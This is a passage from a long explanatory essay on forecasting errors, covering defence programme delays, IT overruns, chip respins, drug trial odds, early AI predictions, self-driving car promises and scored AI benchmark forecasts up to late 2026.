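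Planners who had read a few of DOT&E's reports had good reason to expect problems of this kind. The report for 2015 said that operational tests had found problems missed during development, "as in previous years", and the report for 2016 added that such problems often can't be found in any other way. Judging by the reviews, many programmes probably had too little time to deal with such faults, though the reviews don't show what share of all programmes did.

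### Weapons programmes in 2026

Schedules have not become noticeably more realistic since then. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that delays persisted across the largest programmes, "signaling overly optimistic time frames". The 43 programmes that had already delivered a usable weapon took 11 years on average. Another 17 had not yet delivered one and expected to take more than 12.

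GAO was also concerned about delivery dates that had not moved. Two of the programmes it examined in detail had officially postponed delivery by about a year or more. Another eight had postponed earlier steps, such as operational tests or the decision to start full production. If the tests finish later and the delivery date stays the same, less time is left for repairs.

The two aircraft below show why a delay to testing is not always a delay caused by what the tests found.

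The MQ-25 Stingray is an uncrewed aircraft that will refuel the Navy's fighters from aircraft carriers. The Navy has delayed its first operational use by two and a half years and the end of its first operational tests by 26 months. Officials told GAO that the delays were mainly due to difficulties in building the first test aircraft and in qualifying parts (proving that they meet their specifications). Some parts may have failed their own tests, but the complete aircraft had not yet flown at that point. According to Defense Daily's *Navy’s MQ-25A Unmanned Tanker Finishes First Test Flight* (2026), the first flight took place on April 25, a year later than planned. A strike at Boeing, which makes the aircraft, is expected to delay the production of test aircraft by a further seven months.

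The Navy approved the start of production in May, a month after that flight. It intends to buy three aircraft before developmental testing ends in early 2028, and will then have 24 months to resolve important problems before deciding on full production. This schedule leaves time for repairs, but Boeing might still have to change aircraft it has already built if testing finds a serious fault. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that the Navy was preparing to send the aircraft to a carrier for its first trials at sea.

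Boeing also makes the T-7A, a jet for training Air Force pilots. Most of its developmental testing should now end in April 2028, and the rest in May 2029. GAO attributes the delays largely to extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and test aircraft that could not fly because of problems with maintenance staff and a shortage of spare parts. Flight tests also revealed some problems, which led officials to put the most important tests first and postpone others. But a schedule that allowed extra time only for fixing design faults would still have been too short, because the shortage of spare parts also delayed testing.

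The Air Force decided to start producing the T-7A in April 2026, when it had limited test results. Its managers argue that a major hardware change is unlikely, and that waiting is also risky because the current trainer is 60 years old. GAO replies that heavy overlap between testing and production often raises costs and causes further delays.

Other programmes fit the original claim more closely. The Army's Precision Strike Missile failed in the first phase of operational testing, and the decision on full production moved back six months. The makers of the Navy's new MK 54 MOD 2 torpedo have postponed it repeatedly. GAO sees this as part of a recurring pattern in which planners start with an optimistic schedule and then adjust it for technical difficulties, problems in testing and limited funding.

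Some planners know that they have left no room for a failure. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that officials told GAO there was "effectively zero margin left in the schedule" for an Air Force hypersonic cruise missile, even though the Air Force had cut the number of test flights from seven to five. One serious failure would probably prevent the program from completing all five in time.

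The Army went further with the aircraft that will replace many of its Black Hawk helicopters. A 2024 analysis showed that production could start as much as 18 months late. Senior leaders later decided to start it 18 months early. They may have had good military reasons, but they must have known about the risk. In cases like this, a better estimate of repair time would not have changed the schedule, because the people setting it already had such an estimate and chose an earlier date.

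### Software projects

Researchers have measured the overruns of many software projects, but they know less about how much of the excess comes from testing. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects. On average, the projects cost 27% more than planned. But one in six, which they called black swans, went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%.

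These few projects account for the whole average overrun. If a sixth of the projects ran 200% over budget and the overall average was 27%, the other five-sixths must have averaged about 8% under budget. A manager could run several projects that finished close to budget, conclude that the firm estimates well, and then have a ruinous overrun on the next one.

One of these disasters happened at the clothing company Levi Strauss, which planned to replace its old computer systems for under $5 million. When it switched to the new system, it could not fill orders and had to close its three American distribution centres for a week. It took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings. The trouble became obvious only when the company depended on the system, and a realistic trial should catch that kind of failure.

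Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues later collected data on 5,392 projects for *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022). They found that the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. This makes it hard to choose a safety margin. Adding the average overrun of 27% to every budget in the 2011 sample would have given most projects more than they needed and the worst sixth far too little.

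Smaller overruns may be more common than the 2011 figures suggest. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60 to 80% of projects needed more work or time than planned, with average overruns of 30 to 40%. The surveys covered different kinds of projects, and some companies include a reserve in the approved budget, so the results need not conflict.

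The causes that surveys identify depend heavily on who answers. When Lederer and Prasad asked managers in the 1990s why software estimates were wrong, the managers gave the most weight to frequent change requests from users. Overlooked tasks also ranked near the top. Users often ask for a change after trying an early version, so some of their requests result from testing.

*Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error* (Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) compares three ways of finding out why estimates were wrong: interviews with employees of one software company, employees' reports on 68 completed projects, and analysis of the figures for those projects. The three methods suggested different causes. Employees tended to blame inaccurate estimates on things outside their control and to credit accurate ones to their own skill. A survey may therefore find users to blame partly because it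 did not include them.

Planners can foresee that software will have faults, since Brooks was already warning managers about them in 1975. The prominence of overlooked tasks suggests that many planners still leave something out. But the large collections of IT projects record how late each project was and what it cost, not the stage at which it fell behind, so they can't show that unplanned repairs were the main cause of delays.

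### Chips

Chip designers have a much clearer test to pass. They can't alter a finished chip's circuits the way a programmer can alter code, so a serious fault usually means correcting the design and manufacturing the chip again, which engineers call a respin. A respin takes months and can cost millions of dollars, so designers simulate a chip at length before having it made.

Every two years, the Wilson Research Group surveys chip designers for Siemens, which sells them software. In 2020, 32% of projects produced a chip whose first manufactured version worked well enough to need no respin, meaning a revised design and another round of manufacturing. The share fell to 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, the lowest in about 20 years of surveys. Logic errors in the design were the leading cause of respins. Harry Foster of Siemens links the decline to the growing complexity of chips.

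In the 2024 survey, 86% of projects needed at least one respin (another manufacturing run), but only 75% finished behind schedule. If the same projects answered both questions, at least 11% needed a respin and still finished on time, so some planners must have allowed for one. The share could be higher, because some projects may have run late without needing a respin.

Chip designers also typically spend around half of a project checking the design for faults before manufacture, the share Brooks recommended for software. Three-quarters of projects are late anyway, which suggests that allowing a large share of the schedule for checking is not enough if the whole schedule is too short. In an industry survey, the share of designs that needed no correction after they were first manufactured fell from 32% in 2020 to 14% in 2024. Part of this fall could come from changes in who answers the survey,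 but it is large, and anyone who based a schedule on the 2020 figure would have been too optimistic by 2024.

### Medicines

Drug companies keep the best records of failures in testing because regulators require trials in a fixed order. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, and two data companies followed thousands of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and measured how often programmes moved from each stage to the next.

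| Stage | Share that moved on | Chance of approval on entering this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Phase 2 is the hardest stage because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Every abandoned programme counts as a failure, even if the company dropped it for commercial reasons, so the figures somewhat overstate how often the science failed.

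The drug industry plans for failure more openly than any other industry discussed here. Companies routinely multiply a drug's expected earnings by its chance of passing the remaining trials. They also develop several drugs at once. If each drug entering phase 1 has a 7.9% chance of approval and they succeed or fail independently, a company with ten has a 56% chance of getting at least one approved, and a company with 30 has a 92% chance.

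This does more to protect the company's finances than to make a forecast about any single drug accurate. An announcement that a medicine could reach patients in 2030 usually assumes that the drug will pass every trial. Adding months to the schedule won't make an ineffective drug work, so the forecaster needs to state a probability of failure instead of allowing extra time.

Some researchers hope that AI will improve the odds by choosing better molecules or biological targets. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) collected the early results. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, 21 (88%) succeeded. Four of the ten that had completed phase 2 succeeded.

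The phase 1 result is clearly better than the usual 52%, even allowing for differences in how the studies counted success. It suggests that AI helps find molecules the body tolerates. The phase 2 result is much less informative. With four successes in ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74%, a range that includes the industry's 29%. If both early rates held up and the later stages went as usual, about 18% of these drugs would win approval, more than twice the normal share, but this estimate depends heavily on the ten drugs in phase 2.

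The next major test is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, the 18 who took the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. The trial was mainly designed to check safety. The highest dose also did best of three dosing plans, each tried on a small group, so the optimizer's curse is a reason to expect a smaller benefit in the next trial.

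Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, but on the industry's past record, a drug at this stage has about an even chance of approval. Among other drugs for the same disease, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa both failed in phase 3 after encouraging phase 2 trials, while nerandomilast succeeded.

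## Early AI predictions and self-driving cars

For decades, AI was a standard example of a technology that arrived later than its makers expected. This reputation came largely from a few predictions made in the 1950s and 1960s.

### What the founders predicted

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

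The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. The theorem prediction is harder to score because people disagree about which theorems are important. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Even if this counts, it came 29 years after the deadline.

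In an email exchange with Rapaport, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). This view is reasonable only if the ten-year deadline he gave didn't matter.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967, he expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation, or by roughly the mid-1990s. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to improve its own design would lead to an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970, he had moved his date for such a machine 16 years later, to 1994, give or take ten years.

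These quotations come from *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), which traced many famous predictions to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate how extreme they were. The most notorious is from a Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot called Shakey could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. The quotation is therefore too unreliable to count as a failed forecast.

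Simon did predict in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. But he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. His prediction was therefore less extreme about jobs than it sounds, though still far too optimistic about what machines could do by 1980.

The founders were probably also more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that these researchers were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys.

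Early predictions were wrong partly because the programs worked only on simplified problems. When Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, it was growing very quickly. By the time he returned as a graduate student, researchers had learned that their methods didn't seem to work on larger, more complicated problems. The makers of the leak detector were in a similar position, because its parts had all worked on the bench.

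The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the 1960s in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. But it would have been hard to know this at the time. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compare Dreyfus with the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field. They say the scientists should have been the more reliable forecasters by every reasonable measure.

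### Always about 20 years away

A well-known joke is that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They classified 62 of these as expert and 33 as non-expert, and found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

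Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no better than anyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this comparison was a mistake. The spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer, rather than whether the person was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by each person's field.

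| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and those trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. The cluster remains after the correction in every group except "other people", although nearly two-thirds of all the predictions fall outside it.

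In a later poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date given for an even chance of this was 2040, again a little over 25 years away.

None of this shows that most of the predictions were too optimistic. As with cultured meat, the most optimistic predictions are the first that can be scored. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could find forecasts that were too early but none that were too late.

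The collection also overrepresents people with exciting things to say. After removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compared the remaining 65 predictions with surveys of similar people, and the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually early even for this collection, so the whole field's reputation is based partly on a few statements.

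### The game of Go

Forecasters were too pessimistic about Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. After Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a New York Times reporter that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The reporter later recalled this prediction in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald. In March 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue's victory, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* says this came a decade earlier than many people had predicted.

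People who built such programs made better forecasts than Hut, but not all of them expected AlphaGo. The blog Infoproc (2014) quotes a Wired article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years". A machine did so in two. The same article notes that Deep Blue's chief engineer, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, had made much the same forecast in 2007, and treats this as a reason for caution. Hsu's forecast looked like another over-optimistic one in 2014, but it turned out to be almost exactly right two years later.

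Chess and Go are similar tests of ability, and neither involves customers, regulators or unpredictable streets that could cause delays. Yet the best-known forecast for chess was 30 years too early, and the one for Go was about 80 years too late. A possible explanation from Armstrong and Sotala is that people can estimate fairly well how long hard work will take but can't predict when someone will have a new idea. AlphaGo depended on a new combination of neural networks and search, and few outsiders could have known how close its makers were to succeeding.

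### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The forecast was nearly right about AI's ability to read some kinds of scan. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that their system had outperformed all six radiologists in a mammogram-reading test. But the advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. American hospitals still had too few of them in 2025, when training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record number of places, more than 1,200. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant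 only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to do, and carry out procedures. Suppose reading images takes 40% of their time, and AI halves it. The same work then takes 80% as long, so each radiologist can handle 25% more patients. If quicker and cheaper scans lead doctors to order 30% more of them, hospitals will need more radiologists. Hinton's prediction about jobs could therefore have been wrong even if the software had improved as much as he expected.

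### Promised dates for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best case for comparing AI with other technologies, because companies named dates, tested on public roads and had to report many of their accidents. In 2009, Google began the project that later became Waymo, and by late 2010 its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without the driver having to take over. Some experts had not expected this much progress. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers.

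After those early successes, companies promised products.

| Company and date | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Affordable self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Nissan's 2020 models still needed an attentive driver |
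| Ford, August 2016 | A taxi service by 2021, using cars with no steering wheel | Ford gave up in 2022, when its partner Argo AI closed |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
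| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis in two years of production, starting in 2020 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all kinds in October 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

The table lists some of the best-known promises, so it can't show what share of all such forecasts failed. But every promise in it was too optimistic, including those from several of the largest companies in the field. As with cultured meat, most of the companies stood to gain from predicting an early date.

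### What road testing revealed

Engineers soon had a car that could handle an ordinary drive. The remaining problems were mostly situations so rare that a single driver might never meet them. In 2015, Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, showed an audience one such situation, in which a car encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road with a broom. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. Waymo then corrected the software in all of its cars, which is far easier than teaching every human driver to handle the same situation.

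Some of the faults arose in ordinary situations. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it lost the record of where she had been heading. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, which was a failure of planning because such pedestrians are easy to foresee in any city. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was looking at a phone. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

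The accident that ended Cruise was much stranger. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The software misclassified this as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over after side collisions, so the car dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had a software update ready within about five weeks, but by then California had suspended its permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped all driverless operations and never resumed driverless rides for the public. General Motors ended its funding in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Extra months for repairs would not have saved Cruise's schedule, because the company had lost the regulators' trust.

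### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American road accidents killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If self-driving cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be

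e^(−1.09n/100,000,000)

To be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs them to drive so far without a death that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. The chance falls to about 5% at the distance where human drivers would cause three deaths on average, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is 3 × 100 million / 1.09, or about 275 million miles.

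The figure of 275 million miles is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover even the 275 million. If the engineers changed the software significantly during that time, the earlier miles would be weaker evidence about the new version.

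No company could finish such a test before it went into business. Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, mostly with an employee at the wheel. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have an 80% chance of covering that distance without a death. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public that October, its passengers were therefore still part of a test, statistically speaking. Small trials usually miss rare faults, and this is an extreme case of that problem.

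### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million every three months, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, they must have passed 275 million in July.

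Waymo can't use the simplest version of the test, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The human death rate also counts deaths regardless of fault and includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow a more reliable comparison. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. At junctions, they had 15 collisions with other vehicles that caused injuries, while human drivers would have had about 404. A difference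 this large can't be chance. The comparison covers five cities, and results could differ in a city with heavy snow.

Waymo's service is also growing quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that it provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by 2026, when it was operating in 15 American markets. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described an expansion in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within one week. Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists eight more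 countries. Driverless taxis also run in China, where Baidu was providing 250,000 rides a week in late 2025.

Even Waymo, the American leader, is well behind its own schedule. In 2018, it said that its 20,000 Jaguars could provide a million trips a day. It now provides 500,000 rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is one-fourteenth of that. The company aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), about five years late. To get there, it would first have to double its fleet to 8,000 in the last ten weeks of 2026. Tesla is further behind. It is expanding its service, but it is nowhere near the million cars it promised for 2020, given that Waymo leads the American market with about 4,000.

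Outside forecasters disagree about how fast the growth will continue. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert in a large forecasting panel expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), expected it to only double each year, reaching 2.2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with each set of regulations. Waymo's rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and 2026, but they had tripled by October 2024, so growth since then has been slower than the experts' forecast requires.

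The companies that promised driverless taxis correctly predicted that the technology would work, but they expected it too soon. Google predicted five years, but service took eight years to reach a small part of one metropolitan area and well over ten to reach most of the cities that Waymo serves today. Ford and General Motors also promised driverless taxis, but other companies run the ones that arrived. An investor who had correctly predicted the technology in 2017 could still have lost their whole investment by backing Argo AI. Nissan promised a self-driving car that ordinary people could buy, which is harder to deliver than a taxi service because a taxi company can choose its streets, keep its cars off the road in bad weather and have staff ready to help when one gets stuck.

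## Forecasts of AI ability since 2021, scored

Since 2021, researchers have asked forecasters to predict how well the best AI system will do on a particular test by a particular date. This is a narrower question than when a driverless taxi service will open, which is what the companies promising them were predicting. The forecasts are fairly easy to score because the organisers fix the question in advance and keep everyone's answers. Most have turned out too pessimistic, with important exceptions.

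### The first contests

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The earliest forecasts were for June 2022.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
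| Something Something V2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered | Recognising pictures that someone has subtly changed to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH had been about 7%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. Their only over-optimistic forecast was for the altered pictures, which test whether a system stays reliable when someone tries to trick it.

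The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

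A 2.3% chance is about one in 43, so a good forecaster could give that answer once and be unlucky. But superforecasters and experts also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

### A monthly panel

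The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so the review also covers Todd's own mistakes.

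One question was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

The panel did no better on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2030 forecast came true about five years early. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025. The test's questions change over time, which may explain the difference.

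This result comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had each solved one. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was much too low, but a difference of three problems on one small test is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving overall.

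The panel also predicted time horizons. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines these as the length of software task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When a survey of the panel opened on 20 April 2026, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October considered that on track.

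Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, for example) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's prediction of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

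The panel has become more optimistic about AI's importance. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the most common view among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade", in the same class as credit cards, to "technology of the century", alongside electricity. But the median expert still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) only in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as they do.

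### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

LEAP asked its experts about a milestone that was easier to reach, because it also counted AI that "substantially" helped people find a solution. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

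According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported in late 2025 that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help for the first time. The problem was minor. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

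A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), which adds that AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

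The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had therefore expected to wait about 30 years for something that took less than two. Mathematicians were just as surprised. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

AI's share of the credit depends on the problem. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. That clearly satisfies LEAP's wording, but it would not satisfy Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site that requires an AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the result. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035, which could still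 prove too pessimistic or too optimistic about journal publication.

Humans may also have been able to prove the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. Even if it is correct, it does little to support the forecast of 2054, because AI solved so many other problems in the same few months.

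### A survey that came close

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. It found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The research group Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
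|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
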